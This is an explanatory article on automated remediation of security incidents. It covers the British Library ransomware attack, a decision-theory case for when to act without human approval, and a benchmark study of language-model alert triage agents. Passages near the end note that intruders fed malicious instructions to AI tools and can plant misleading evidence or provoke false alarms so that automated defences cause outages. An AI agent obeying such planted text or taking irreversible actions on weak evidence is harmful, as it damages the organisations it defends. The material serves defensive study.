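# Automated remediation of security incidents and the limits of AI systems for judging incident severity

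## How security incidents are triaged, rated and fixed

Automated remediation uses software to contain a cyberattack, remove what the attacker left behind and restore service. In large organisations, this work usually belongs to a security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors systems for attacks and responds to them. Detection tools send the team alerts about possible attacks, but most alerts come from harmless activity. An incident is a confirmed or strongly suspected compromise, and a single incident can set off many alerts.

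Software has long carried out some of the simpler responses. More recently, organisations have begun letting language models investigate alerts, rate how serious an incident is and, in some cases, choose and carry out the fix. People disagree about auto-remediation, in which nobody approves the particular action. Attackers move fast and alert queues are long, so waiting for a person gives attackers more time to do damage. But a wrong action can take down a working service, and some actions cannot be undone.

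### One attack, from alert to rebuild

NIST, the US standards institute, long taught incident response as a cycle of four stages: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and review. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) replaced the cycle with a model in which "detect", "respond" and "recover" make up the response and everything else is continuous preparation. NIST made the change because incidents used to be rare and over in a day or two, whereas recovery now often takes weeks or months. The older stage names are still useful for describing what happens in a real case.

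Ransomware hit the British Library, the UK's national library, in October 2023, and its report *Learning Lessons from the Cyber-Attack* (2024) gives a timeline of the attack. Forensic advisers later found signs of an intruder on the network at 23:29 on Wednesday 25 October, and of movement around it at 23:32. The first server on which they could detect the intruder was one that contractors and administrators used for remote work. The attackers most likely got in with an administrator's credentials that they had stolen or guessed. Monitoring software automatically blocked the suspicious activity at 00:21, and an alert reached the IT security manager at 01:15.

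The next step was triage, the decision whether to dismiss an alert or escalate it for deeper investigation, and how soon. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical SOC in which "tier 1" analysts do this first sorting, tier 2 investigates what they pass on, and tier 3 does forensics and hunts for attackers that no tool has flagged. At the Library, the security manager did the first sorting. The manager extended the automatic block beyond its preset expiry, ran a vulnerability scan that found nothing, watched the activity log, and escalated to the infrastructure team at 07:00. That team went through the logs in detail and saw nothing obviously malicious. It reset the password and unblocked the account later that day.

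The Library now believes that the intruder was scouting. At 01:30 on Saturday 28 October, about 440 gigabytes of data left the network. The Library's internet provider identified the transfer only after the Library had raised the alarm. At 07:35 a member of the technology staff could not get onto the network. Rating the incident's severity then took less than two hours. The technology team confirmed a probable cyberattack, and the business continuity manager invoked the crisis plan at 09:15. By the time the crisis team met at 10:00, the severity was clear from the damage. The team met over WhatsApp because email was down.

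Containment means stopping an incident from spreading. *I've Been Hit By Ransomware!*, a checklist from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), begins with disconnecting the affected machines, or the whole network if several parts look affected. Switching machines off is a last resort because it destroys evidence in their memory. CISA also advises responders to coordinate the isolation and talk by phone, since attackers may be reading the organisation's messages and may release ransomware widely if they realise they have been detected. Fast but partial containment can therefore make things worse. Incident handlers do most of this work, but Nelson and colleagues note that leadership may have authority over high-impact steps such as shutting down a critical service.

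Eradication covers deleting the malware, closing breached accounts and fixing the flaws that let the attacker in. CISA's *Federal Government Cybersecurity Incident & Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2021) tells responders to account for every means of access before they start, because attackers often keep several back doors and can return to machines already cleaned. The Library's password reset on 26 October was an eradication step taken before anyone knew how far the intruder had got. Nobody knows whether the attackers came back through the same account, because they destroyed too much for investigators to identify the exact point of entry.

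During recovery, staff check backups for tampering, restore essential services first and ask each system's owner to confirm that it works. A designated IT or security authority then declares the incident over. The British Library had safe copies of its digital collections but no working servers to restore them to. It brought back a searchable catalogue on 15 January 2024, but some of its major software could never be restored in its old form.

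People overruling the software explains only part of the incident. The monitoring software's block came 52 minutes after the first trace of the intruder, and people later lifted it. But the software did not isolate the intrusion at its source, and its block would have lapsed if the security manager had not extended it. In its *Statement on British Library's 2023 ransomware attack* (2025), the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, blames the escalation on an administrator account without multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password). The Library itself calls that only a likely contributor.

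### Four judgements that one label hides

Nelson and colleagues advise teams to verify that a reported incident has occurred, then estimate its severity and how urgently they need to respond. A team's confidence that the incident occurred is a fourth judgement, and in practice the four can vary independently.

Whether an alert is real is a separate question from how strongly the evidence supports a verdict. The Library's infrastructure team found nothing obviously malicious, but that was weak evidence that the alert was harmless, because the gang involved habitually deletes log files. A verdict of "probably harmless, four chances in five" instead of "harmless" might have kept the block in place. Such figures are useful only if they are well calibrated, meaning that about four in five of the alerts given this verdict really are harmless.

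Severity is how much harm the incident does or could do. Nelson and colleagues suggest judging it from the importance of the affected system, the effect on operations and data, the stage the attack has reached, who the attacker seems to be, and how recoverable the damage is. None of this depends on how likely the alert is to be real. A possible takeover of an administrator's account is severe if true, even when it is probably nothing. Common malware on one laptop can be certain and minor, and CISA leaves most such cases out of its procedure for major incidents. (The familiar 0-to-10 CVSS score is something else again: it rates flaws in software.)

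Urgency is how fast the harm grows while nobody acts. If attackers have already copied a database and lost their access, the incident is severe, but delaying the next containment step by ten minutes may change little. If ransomware has just begun to spread from a single laptop, the damage so far is slight, but the same delay can greatly increase it.

Many tools reduce an incident's severity to "high", "medium" or "low". A "medium" may then be a certain nuisance or an unlikely catastrophe, which call for different responses. The alert also contains less information about severity than about the other judgements in triage. Most of the evidence is in other systems, which have to be checked to find out what the account could reach, which service runs on the machine and whether the same intruder is elsewhere. Nelson and colleagues call estimating an incident's magnitude one of the hardest parts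 of the work. They warn that a superficial search leads to underestimates, and the attack then continues wherever nobody looked. The same can happen when an analyst is in a hurry or a language model stops after two log queries.

### The common actions and how to reverse them

In July 2025, CISA released a planning tool for containing and evicting intruders (*Eviction Strategies Tool Released*, 2025). It lists 152 countermeasures, from "Quarantine Suspicious Files" to "Rebuild Compromised Host", but most day-to-day remediation uses a handful of them.

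| Action | What it disrupts | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Block an internet address | Legitimate users who share the address, perhaps a supplier or a whole office | Remove the rule |
| Isolate a computer | Its user's work, or every service it runs for others | Reconnect it; transactions missed meanwhile may stay lost |
| Disable an account | The person, and any scheduled job that signs in under that name | Re-enable it and rerun the failed jobs |
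| Rotate credentials (replace passwords and keys) | Every program that still holds the old secret | Returning to a leaked secret is unsafe, so staff must update each program |
| Delete files | Whatever depends on them, and the evidence in them | Restore from a clean backup, if one exists |
| Rebuild a server | Its services for hours or days, and any data newer than the last backup | No direct undo |

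The table is only a rough guide, because the target matters as much as the action. Isolating a receptionist's laptop disrupts one person's work for an afternoon, while isolating the server that checks everyone's passwords can stop the whole organisation, even though the command is the same and just as easy to reverse. Engineers call the number of systems and people that a wrong action would affect its blast radius.

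Some actions also require a specific procedure, and someone who knows only which action to take can get it wrong. One entry on CISA's list is to twice reset the password of the Windows account that signs everyone's login tickets. Windows networks accept tickets under both the current and the previous password, so a forged ticket still works after one reset. But two resets in quick succession can also invalidate legitimate tickets.

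A remediation action often has a less destructive version. Quarantine moves a suspicious file where it cannot run and keeps it for study, so a mistake does little harm. Copying a machine's disk and memory before a rebuild preserves the evidence, but it doesn't recover the hours lost to the rebuild.

### Playbooks, automatic blocks and agents

A playbook is a response procedure written in advance. People originally carried out the steps themselves, but tools for security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) run playbooks as programs. A set condition triggers the program, which then follows fixed steps with fixed branches. In a small cloud computing example from CISA, if someone creates a firewall rule that opens a system to the entire internet, software can delete the rule at once and notify both its creator and the security team.

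Automated response is established practice, and official guidance encourages it within limits. Nelson and colleagues suggest that organisations consider letting antivirus software quarantine malware, moving a compromised machine to an isolated network automatically, or authorising an internet provider to act by itself against a large flood of hostile traffic. They add that incident handlers should also be able to choose actions manually. At the British Library, one product prevented the encryption of laptops and desktops, but older software on the servers failed to stop it there.

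Such automation is tolerable mostly because someone can examine it beforehand. An engineer can read the rule, list the cases in which it will fire, try it on last month's logs and limit what it touches. The Library's block also had an expiry time. These checks are possible because the rule is fixed, which is also its weakness. CISA warns responders to check that a suspected intruder is not an administrator using remote tools to install updates. A fixed rule can make that distinction only if its writer foresaw the case and supplied the data for it.

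A language model can look for the missing context. *The Evolution of Agentic AI in Cybersecurity* (Vinay, 2025) surveys the change from models that only summarised alerts to agents, which are language models connected to tools. The model reads the alert, forms a guess, picks a tool, reads the result, revises its plan and repeats. The tool might be a search in the SIEM (security information and event management) system, which collects an organisation's logs. Given the Library's alert, an agent might look up who owned the account, check whether a contractor had maintenance booked that night and search for the same sign-in on other servers. It would then disable the account, isolate the server or close the alert. The agent would choose these steps as it worked, so nobody could review the sequence beforehand.

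Vinay describes how each round of the loop can entrench an early wrong guess, because the guess leads to a poorly chosen query whose results then seem to support it. An agent that has concluded the contractor is at work may search only for signs of maintenance. Human investigators do this too, and how often either does it is an empirical question.

One partial remedy is to let the agent act only through a fixed set of functions, each with set inputs, and to log every call. If no function switches off a firewall rule, the agent cannot switch one off through these functions. This recovers some of a playbook's predictability, but only in the form of the agent's actions. As Vinay points out, a correctly formatted request can still rest on a misreading of the evidence. For example, the agent could issue a valid command to isolate server 14 when a different server is the compromised one.

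### Counting the errors

A system that sorts alerts can treat a harmless alert as an attack, which is a false positive, or dismiss a real attack, which is a false negative. Precision is the share of escalated alerts that are real attacks. Recall is the share of real attacks that the system escalates, and the false-negative rate is the share it dismisses.

Real attacks are scarce among alerts. Ndichu and colleagues cite a measurement in one large SOC that linked only about 0.01% of daily alerts to true attacks. Other centres will differ, but take that figure and suppose a system that catches nine attacks in ten and wrongly escalates 1% of harmless alerts. Out of 100,000 alerts:

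| | Real attack | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated | 9 | 1,000 | 1,009 |
| Dismissed | 1 | 98,990 | 98,991 |
| Total | 10 | 99,990 | 100,000 |

The system catches 9 of 10 attacks, a recall of 90%, but only 9 of its 1,009 escalations are real, a precision of a little under 1%. If each escalation automatically isolated a computer, about 111 harmless machines would go offline for every attack caught. For half of its escalations to be real attacks at the same recall, the system would have to cut its false positives from 1,000 to nine. This is the base-rate problem, which Ndichu and colleagues count among the main causes of alert fatigue.

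The same table shows why some headline figures are uninformative. This system's accuracy, the share of all alerts that it sorts correctly, is 99.0%, but a system that dismissed every alert would score 99.99% and catch no attacks. The term "false-positive rate" can also mislead because it is used in two ways. Its standard definition is the share of harmless alerts that the system escalates, here 1%, but people also use it for the share of escalations that are false, here 99%.

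Precision is fairly easy to check in a working SOC, because analysts look at what the system escalates. Recall is much harder to check, because somebody has to find the attacks among the 98,991 alerts the system closed. For two days, the Library's decision to unblock the account would have appeared in such a table as a correct dismissal.

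## When acting without a person is worth the risk

Software that responds to alerts by itself can use a simple rule from decision theory, which weighs the harm of a false positive against the harm of a false negative. The rule is only as reliable as the estimates behind it, but it explains why the same evidence can justify isolating one machine and not another.

### The threshold for acting

Let *p* be the probability that the attack is real. Let *L* be the loss that acting now would avert if it is real, minus any disruption the action causes. Let *C* be the cost of the action if there is no attack. *L* and *C* have to be in the same unit, such as thousands of pounds.

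If the system acts, its expected cost is (1 − p) × C, the chance that the action was unwarranted times what an unwarranted action costs. If it does nothing, its expected cost is p × L. Acting is the better bet when p × L is larger than (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to:

p > C / (C + L)

Suppose that isolating an employee's laptop needlessly does 1 unit of harm, and isolating it during a real attack prevents 20. Isolation is then worthwhile if the probability of an attack is above 1/21, or about 5%. For a payroll server, where a needless isolation does 50 units of harm and the benefit is still 20, the threshold rises to 50/70, or about 71%.

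An estimated 30% chance of an attack therefore justifies isolating the laptop but not the server. Doing nothing has an expected loss of 6 for either machine, while isolation has an expected loss of 0.7 for the laptop and 35 for the server. A single confidence cut-off for every machine would be wrong for at least one of these two.

### Accurate systems and rare attacks

The base-rate problem can keep even a very accurate system well below the server's threshold. Suppose 10 of 10,000 alerts are real, and a system has 99% sensitivity (recall) and 99% specificity, meaning that it leaves alone 99% of harmless alerts. On average, it will act on 9.9 real attacks and 99.9 harmless alerts, so only about 9% of its actions will respond to real attacks.

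If every action isolates a laptop, the system averts losses of 198 and causes about 100 in needless disruption, which is acceptable. Isolating a payroll server each time would avert the same 198 but cause 4,995 in needless disruption. To break even on servers at the same sensitivity, the system could raise only about four false alarms among the 9,990 harmless alerts, a specificity of 99.96%.

Even the laptop result is fragile, because the example assumes that one alert in 1,000 is real. At the one in 10,000 that Ndichu and colleagues cite, the system's precision would drop to about 1%, below even the laptop's threshold. The share of real attacks can be smaller still further upstream. The security vendor behind CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) counts 14 million detection leads a day and about 36,000 customer notifications a year, or one notification for roughly every 142,000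 leads. (A lead is a rawer signal than an alert, and several may belong to one attack.)

The 99% figures are assumptions, and real miss rates have to be measured in controlled tests. The 9% is also an average over everything the system flags, and some alerts will have much stronger evidence than others. A system that gave each alert its own well-calibrated probability could isolate the server in the few cases above 71% and leave the rest to people.

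### Setting the threshold from calibrated confidence

Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, simulated a version of this for escalation, where a false alarm uses an analyst's time but takes nothing offline. They set a penalty of 10 for a missed attack and 1 for a false alarm. The formula then gives an escalation threshold of 1/11, or 9.09%.

The alerts were records of network traffic from UNSW-NB15, a public benchmark with labelled attacks. Two ordinary machine-learning classifiers, a logistic regression and a random forest (which averages many decision trees), estimated the probability that each record was malicious. Fixed rules stood in for the analysts. The baseline rule escalated any record with a raw probability of at least 50%. A stricter rule, meant to imitate analysts who act only when highly confident, required 70%. The third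 rule first calibrated the probabilities, then applied the 9.09% threshold.

| Classifier | Escalation rule | Missed attacks | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Raw score, 50% | 23,693 | 12,959 | 249,889 |
| Logistic regression | Raw score, 70% | 32,490 | 9,285 | 334,185 |
| Logistic regression | Calibrated, 9.09% | 2,286 | 20,396 | 43,256 |
| Random forest | Raw score, 50% | 27,400 | 12,034 | 286,034 |
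| Random forest | Raw score, 70% | 27,509 | 7,681 | 282,771 |
| Random forest | Calibrated, 9.09% | 77 | 18,007 | 18,777 |

The cost fell by a factor of about 6 for the logistic regression and 15 for the random forest, and the third rule still had the lowest cost at cost ratios from 5:1 to 20:1. But the third rule changed both the calibration and the threshold, so their effects can't be separated from the table. The threshold probably accounts for much of the drop, because a plot in the paper shows the cost rising steeply with the threshold when the calibrated scores are held fixed.

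Some of the paper's other claims are weaker. Chowdhury and Tanvir conclude that showing analysts raw confidence substantially increases misses. In the simulation, this was true for the logistic regression, but the random forest's misses barely changed and its total cost fell slightly. They also added a safety rule that escalates any alert with a calibrated score between 45% and 55%. The rule never changes a decision, because those scores are already far above the 9.09% threshold for escalation.

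Chowdhury and Tanvir used only one dataset and no analysts, leaving an experiment with 40 participants to future work. The dataset is also full of attacks, which makes a low threshold look better than it would where attacks are rare. Moving the logistic regression from the baseline to the third rule caught 21,407 more attacks and raised 7,437 more false alarms, nearly three attacks for each extra false alarm. A SOC where one alert in 10,000 is real could not get that ratio. Scores calibrated on attack-rich data would also overstate the danger there, so the SOC would have to recalibrate on its own alerts, and collecting enough confirmed attacks might take a long time.

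### The price of waiting for approval

Besides letting the system act or doing nothing, an organisation can have the system propose an action and wait for a person to approve it. Requiring approval is worthwhile when the harm a reviewer prevents by stopping wrong actions outweighs the reviewer's time plus the damage done during the delay.

Let *s* be the share of unwarranted actions that the reviewer stops, *D* the damage a real attack does during the wait, and *R* the cost of the reviewer's time. For an action that the system would otherwise carry out by itself, approval pays when:

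(1 − p) × s × C > p × D + R

This example assumes that the reviewer stops 70% of unwarranted actions (the real rate would have to come from studies of analysts), that a short wait during an attack allows 2 of the 20 units of loss, and that each review adds 0.1 units. If the system estimates an 80% chance of an attack on the payroll server, requiring approval prevents an expected 7 units of loss and adds 1.7, so the system should wait. If it estimates a 30% chance of an attack on the laptop, requiring approval prevents 0.49 units and adds 0.7, so it should isolate the laptop without waiting.

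The server result depends on somebody answering promptly. If more than about 8.6 of the 20 units get through during the wait, the approval step does more harm than good. Approval is also less valuable than the inequality suggests, because the inequality leaves out reviewers who refuse a warranted action.

Approval can't make up for poor evidence either. Suppose the system proposes isolating the server whenever it flags an alert, and only 9% of those alerts are real. The same reviewer would let through 30% of the unwarranted isolations, at an average cost of 13.65 per proposal, while the warranted isolations would avert an average of only 1.62. The reviewer would have to stop about 97% of the unwarranted isolations to make the arrangement worthwhile. It would be better to gather more evidence before proposing anything.

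### How fast attackers move

The strongest argument for autonomy is that faster attackers do more damage before a person can respond. Most of the available figures on attacker speed come from vendors that sell automated defences. The vendors draw them from their own customers and investigations, so they are not a random sample of attacks.

A standard measure of an intruder's speed is breakout time, the interval between first access and the move to another machine. CrowdStrike's *Global Threat Report* (2026) put the average for criminal intrusions in 2025 at 29 minutes and the fastest at 27 seconds. In one intrusion, the intruder began taking data out within four minutes of first access. Palo Alto Networks, another vendor, studied over 750 major incidents for its *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026) and reported that the fastest cases went from first access to data theft in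 72 minutes. According to SecureWorld's *The Machine-Speed Mandate*, those cases are the fastest quarter of intrusions, which took 285 minutes a year earlier.

Attackers' AI agents can be quicker. *Скорость автоматизированных атак растёт* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, relays CrowdStrike's account of a campaign against Argentine medical organisations. An agent changed tactics 29 seconds after a defence blocked its first attempt, and 17 minutes later it had taken five password hashes (scrambled copies of passwords) from a server that controls the network's accounts. A person approving each new block would have struggled to keep up.

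The same article describes a September attack on the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, in which AI agents took over once the attackers had got in. The institute's staff detected the intrusion in 19 minutes, took 19 hours to prepare a first response and needed another nine to contain the attack. Automatic containment might have saved most of a day. The case for it is stronger at night and on weekends, when approvers are asleep or away. Sophos (2026), also a vendor, found in 661 cases that attackers launched 88% of ransomware outside business hours.

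*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), from the Google-owned security firm Mandiant, reports that the median time for one criminal group to hand its access to another fell from over eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. But a hand-off does not itself cause damage, and the figure fell largely because the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the initial infection. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* adds that such hand-offs appeared in only 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations. Over the same year, Mandiant's median dwell time, roughly how long an intruder is inside before anyone notices, rose from 11 days to 14. In espionage cases it was 122 days, and waiting ten minutes for approval would have made little difference to most of those.

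Detection can be the bottleneck in fast attacks too. In IBTimes UK's *'Living on Borrowed Time'*, the incident responder David Kennedy describes AI agents that stole a customer's data and encrypted its files within 14 minutes. Nobody noticed for about four and a half hours. Nobody has independently verified the account, but if it is right, removing an approval step would have changed nothing, because there was no alert to respond to.

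Marcus Hutchins, who stopped the WannaCry ransomware worm in 2017, argues in *Machine Speed is a lie* (MalwareTech, 2026) that attackers have used self-spreading programs since the 1980s, and that familiar preventive defences can stop even the fastest attacks without AI. He is right that speed isn't new, and successful prevention removes the need to decide whether to act without a person. But a team whose prevention has already failed still has to make that decision. Sophos also found no major AI-driven change in attackers' behaviour, but its cases end in October 2025, before the agent-run campaigns of 2026.

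Speed is a strong reason to act without a person, but it applies in fewer cases than some vendors suggest. A faster attacker can do more damage before a reviewer replies. If the system is 80% sure that someone is attacking the payroll server, and the whole loss of 20 would happen before a reviewer replies, it should isolate the server at once. If it is only 30% sure, it shouldn't, however fast the attack would be, because isolating the server has an expected cost of 35, compared with an expected loss of 6 from waiting.

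Fast attacks may be easier to recognise. PYMNTS's *AI Cyberattacks Leave Businesses Less Time to Respond* notes that attacks by AI agents can leave telltale bursts of activity. A burst could push the probability past the server's threshold within minutes, although backup and installation software also issues many commands at once.

### Wrong severity ratings and actions with no undo

L is an estimate of severity, specifically of the harm that the action can still prevent, so an error in the severity rating moves the threshold. Suppose the payroll server also holds the keys to the company's backups, making L 200 instead of 20. The right threshold is then 20%, but a system that didn't account for the keys would still not act until the probability of an attack reached 71%. At a 50% probability, not acting would have an expected loss of 100, while acting would have an expected cost of 25.

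Minor alerts pose the same problem. Kutscher advises security teams to treat routine malware as a sign that a more serious intrusion is about to follow, which in effect raises L. If a team raises L from 2 to 20 for malware on a laptop, the threshold for isolating the laptop falls from 33% to 5%. That seems reasonable for an action that causes little disruption, even if most infections never lead to a hand-off.

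A system can also misjudge C. If it mistakes the payroll server for a spare test machine, it may isolate the server on evidence that would barely justify isolating a laptop.

C also depends on how quickly staff can notice and reverse a mistake. If they can put the payroll server back online within minutes, C might be 5 and the threshold 20%. If the action is to wipe the server and there is no current backup, C might be 500 and the threshold 96%. Irreversible actions need a further margin above the threshold because more evidence may arrive. If a new log entry an hour later shows that the action was a mistake, staff can reconnect an isolated server but can't restore a wiped one. Wiping now therefore has to be better than wiping in an hour, as well as better than never wiping.

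With thresholds this high, a little overconfidence can make automated action do more harm than good. A system might report 97% confidence but be right only 90% of the time at that level. Each server wipe would then avert an average loss of 18 and cause an average loss of 50. To tell 97% from 90% with any assurance, a SOC would need roughly a hundred comparable past cases, and few will have that many for one drastic action.

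Doing nothing can also cause irreversible harm. Nobody can retrieve stolen data, and Kutscher describes ransomware groups that go after backups to prevent recovery. An attack on the backups raises L, sometimes enough to justify a drastic response. The attack may also destroy the copies needed to reverse a mistaken response.

### Long investigations and shared models

An agent may take ten steps to reach its proposal, including identifying the machine, finding its owner, choosing the log searches and reading the results. If each step is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, all ten are right about 60% of the time (0.95^10). If a mistake at any step makes the conclusion wrong, 60% is enough to justify isolating the laptop but not the server. Getting all ten right 95% of the time would require about 99.5% accuracy at each step.

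Real investigations don't fit that arithmetic exactly. Some mistakes only waste a query, and a later step can expose an earlier error, so the true figure is better than 60%. But early wrong guesses can lead to searches that seem to confirm them, so an agent's confidence at the end may be a poor guide to whether the whole chain was sound.

Many organisations can also make the same mistake at once. Suppose 1,000 companies use agents that each have a 1% chance of mistaking a particular software update for an attack. If the companies use unrelated systems, about ten of them will isolate healthy servers. If they all use the same model, and it makes the mistake either everywhere or nowhere, there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 go offline together. The average is ten in both cases, but the second is worse because companies that depend on one another would fail at the same time and the specialists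 who could help would be overwhelmed. A cost C calculated for one company leaves out this added harm.

Shared errors also weaken automated double-checking. Two independent checkers that each miss 10% of bad actions would together miss 1%. If the second checker is another copy of the same model reading the same evidence, the pair may miss nearly 10%.

### When the opponent reacts

An attacker who knows that a system takes machines offline automatically may deliberately trigger false alarms so that the defender's own software causes an outage. The calculations above do not account for this, because they treat false alarms as accidents. Under such an attack, the system's past false-alarm rate is a poor guide to its future rate, because the attacker will aim for the cases where an unwarranted action does the most damage.

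An attacker can also manipulate evidence to make a real attack look harmless. CrowdStrike reports that one criminal group used AI-generated scripts to help erase forensic evidence, and that attackers fed malicious instructions to AI tools at more than 90 organisations. Those tools may not have been handling alerts, but an AI agent investigating an intrusion has to read material that the intruder may have written or altered. Its probability estimates can be well calibrated on last year's alerts and still be wrong about an alert designed to mislead it.

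Ndichu and colleagues list robustness against deceptive attackers among the persistent gaps in research on alert screening. People can be deceived too, and the researchers also warn that overloaded analysts fall into habits, such as skimming by severity score, that skilled attackers can exploit. But a person's mistake usually affects one case at a time, whereas an attacker can trigger the same automated mistake repeatedly unless something outside the model limits how many times it can act.

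## Controlled tests of alert triage

The calculations above need a miss rate, which a working SOC can rarely measure. Researchers instead replay recorded attacks in which they know every step, then count how many of the resulting alerts a model dismisses. Models are nearly perfect in some of these tests but miss more than half of the attacks in others. Much of the difference seems to come from how much evidence the researchers give the model and how much it has to find.

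### A test where the model has to search

Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, built a test called ALERT-BENCH, in which a model gets a single alert and must look up everything else. They replayed four days of recorded network activity through Wazuh, an open-source SIEM, and sampled 1,247 of the alerts it raised. An attack caused 225 of them. Of these, 126 came from the intruder guessing directory names on a web server, 94 from scanning the website software WordPress for flaws, three from probing for network services and two from gaining administrator rights. The other 1,022 came from ordinary activity such as people signing in to their email.

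The researchers used GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025, and organised its reasoning in five common ways. The model could search alerts by rule, machine and time, follow a user name or address through the logs, count events and look for unusual spikes. It then had to dismiss or escalate the alert it was investigating.

| Approach | How it works | Attack alerts missed, of 225 |
|---|---|---|
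| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three searches and decides | 91 (40.4%) |
| ReAct | Makes up to five searches, choosing each after reading the last result | 116 (51.6%) |
| Self-Consistency | Runs three ReAct investigations and takes a majority vote | 122 (54.2%) |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticises and revises its own decision | 115 (51.1%) |
| Chain-of-Verification (CoVe) | Investigates, then writes and answers questions to check itself | 158 (70.2%) |

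(The counts for ReAct and Self-Refine follow from other figures in the paper.)

Direct-Prompt, the simplest approach, did best. CoVe used more than six times as much text per alert and missed 67 more attacks. Direct-Prompt's scores imply one false alarm and 91 missed attacks, a poor balance for triage, where a missed attack is usually far worse than a false alarm. If a miss is penalized ten times as heavily as a false alarm, as Chowdhury and Tanvir assumed, a system should accept many more false alarms to avoid even a few of those misses.

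### Why the model closed attack alerts

The researchers kept a full record of all 6,235 investigations, which let them check what the model had done before each mistake.

The clearest pattern is that the model dismissed attack alerts more often when its searches found nothing. ReAct dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches found a record, and 30.3% when at least one did. For Direct-Prompt the figures were 80.0% and 27.6%. A search can miss records of an attack because the model picked the wrong machine, too short a period or a term that the logs don't use. None of the five approaches included a step to check whether the model had looked in enough places before closing the alert.

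Those percentages also explain why ReAct's extra searching made it miss more attacks. In counts, ReAct and Direct-Prompt each missed 47 attacks after finding some records. But ReAct missed another 69 after finding none, compared with 44 for Direct-Prompt, which accounts for the whole gap between them. ReAct more often found no records, and each empty search made it less likely to escalate the alert. It escalated 86.5% of attack alerts when every search found something, but only 11.9% after two empty searches.

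Across the five approaches, 1,148 investigations found no records and ended in dismissal, which was correct in 937 of them (81.6%). Closing alerts at random would have been right about as often, since 82.0% of the alerts in the test were harmless. The model treated the empty searches as evidence that the alerts were harmless, although it had learned nothing from them.

The habit of closing alerts when nothing is known about them would look better in a real SOC than in these tests, because attacks are so much rarer there that closing such an alert is usually right. The habit is dangerous when the alert itself is suspicious. People have it too, as the British Library showed when it unblocked the intruder's account.

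Empty searches preceded 211 of the 602 missed attacks, about 35%. In the other 391, the model found at least some records and still closed the alert, so empty searches are not the main cause of the misses. There may also be some confounding, because alerts that leave few traces elsewhere are harder to investigate by any method.

Self-review also introduced errors. Self-Refine changed 95 decisions when reviewing its own work, correcting 16 and making 79 correct ones wrong. In 74 of the 95 cases it had retrieved nothing new, so it was reinterpreting the same evidence. CoVe corrected 25 decisions and made 132 correct ones wrong. Self-Refine mostly turned dismissals into escalations, which raised its false alarms from 8 to 65, while the number of attacks CoVe caught fell from 121 to 67. These opposite shifts are hard to explain by a general bias towards alarm or calm. More likely, asking the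 model to reconsider prompted it to change its answer whether or not it had a reason to.

Tsegai and colleagues also argue that the model should investigate harder before dismissing an alert than before escalating one, because an analyst will check an escalated alert but nobody may look at a dismissed one again. The model did not do this. The number of searches before the two decisions differed by at most 25%, and four of the five approaches retrieved fewer records before dismissing. ReAct, for example, averaged 0.92 successful searches before a dismissal and 1.24 before an escalation. This is partly the empty-search problem again, because dismissals will follow fewer successful searches if finding nothing leads to dismissal. But it does show that the model had no rule of its own for when it had searched enough.

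The five approaches used the same model but made quite different mistakes. All five missed 26 of the 225 attacks, and at least one caught each of the other 199. Escalating an alert whenever any approach flagged it would have cut the miss rate to 11.6%, but it would also have produced 143 false alarms and required five investigations per alert. If their errors had been independent, all five would have missed only about nine of the same attacks, so running the same model several ways gives some protection, but considerably less than five unrelated systems would.

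### AIDA, the proposed remedy

Tsegai and colleagues then designed a system, AIDA, to prevent these failures. It splits the work among three roles, each handled by a separate call to a language model, and a conventional program that runs the searches. The program writes every result to a log that the three roles can read but not alter, and it records a search that found nothing differently from one that failed to run.

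1. The Strategist reads the alert and requests up to five searches. It must then commit to a written thesis, either "attack" or "harmless", and cite the log entries that support it.
2. The Adversary reads the thesis and the evidence, but not the Strategist's private reasoning. It looks for claims that the log doesn't support, evidence that points the other way and missing information that could change the answer. It can't run searches.
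3. The Judge weighs the thesis and the challenge against the evidence. To escalate, it needs concrete evidence of malicious activity. To dismiss, it needs a positive reason to think the activity harmless, or an investigation complete enough to justify closing the alert.
4. If something important is missing, the Judge says what it is and sends the case back to the Strategist. After three rounds it has to decide.

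The thesis is fixed in writing to give the Adversary a definite claim to attack. The Strategist's reasoning is hidden because the reviewer in Self-Refine had read all of the reasoning behind the first answer and reviewed it badly.

In one case, AIDA received an alert about a user signing in to her email from inside the network. The Strategist found seven sign-ins within three minutes, judged that too fast for a person, and classified the activity as an attack with 95% confidence. The Adversary noted that no sign-in had failed or come from outside the network, and that a mail program reconnecting would produce the same pattern. The Judge agreed with the Adversary and correctly closed the alert.

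On the same 1,247 alerts, AIDA missed 7 attacks, or 3.1% of them. It sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, slightly more than the 18.0% that were attacks. Of the alerts it closed, 99.3% were harmless. It searched more before dismissing an alert than before escalating one, with averages of 4.79 and 2.27 searches. An investigation took 12.7 seconds and cost about 11 cents, so 100,000 alerts would cost roughly $11,000.

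The improvement is large and did not require a newer model. Even so, the researchers present AIDA as support for analysts and recommend that people review high-impact decisions.

### Where the improvement came from

According to the paper's figures, the debate did not catch any attacks that the Strategist had missed. The Judge overturned the Strategist 31 times, each time changing a false alarm to a correct dismissal. When running on GPT-4.1, the Judge also never sent a case back for more evidence, since every investigation ended in the first round.

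In the first stage, the Strategist caught 218 of the 225 attacks and raised 43 false alarms. The entire fall in missed attacks, from 40.4% to 3.1%, happened in this stage. The Adversary and Judge then cut the false alarms to 12.

A smaller experiment on 300 alerts, 54 of them attacks, supports the same conclusion. The Strategist alone caught 92.6% of the attacks, the same share as the full system, while using less than a fifth of the text. It had five false alarms, and the full system had one. When the researchers removed the Judge and let the Adversary, the system's critic, make the final decision, false alarms rose to nine, which is some evidence against giving the critic that role. The experiment was too small to show whether the Adversary itself helps.

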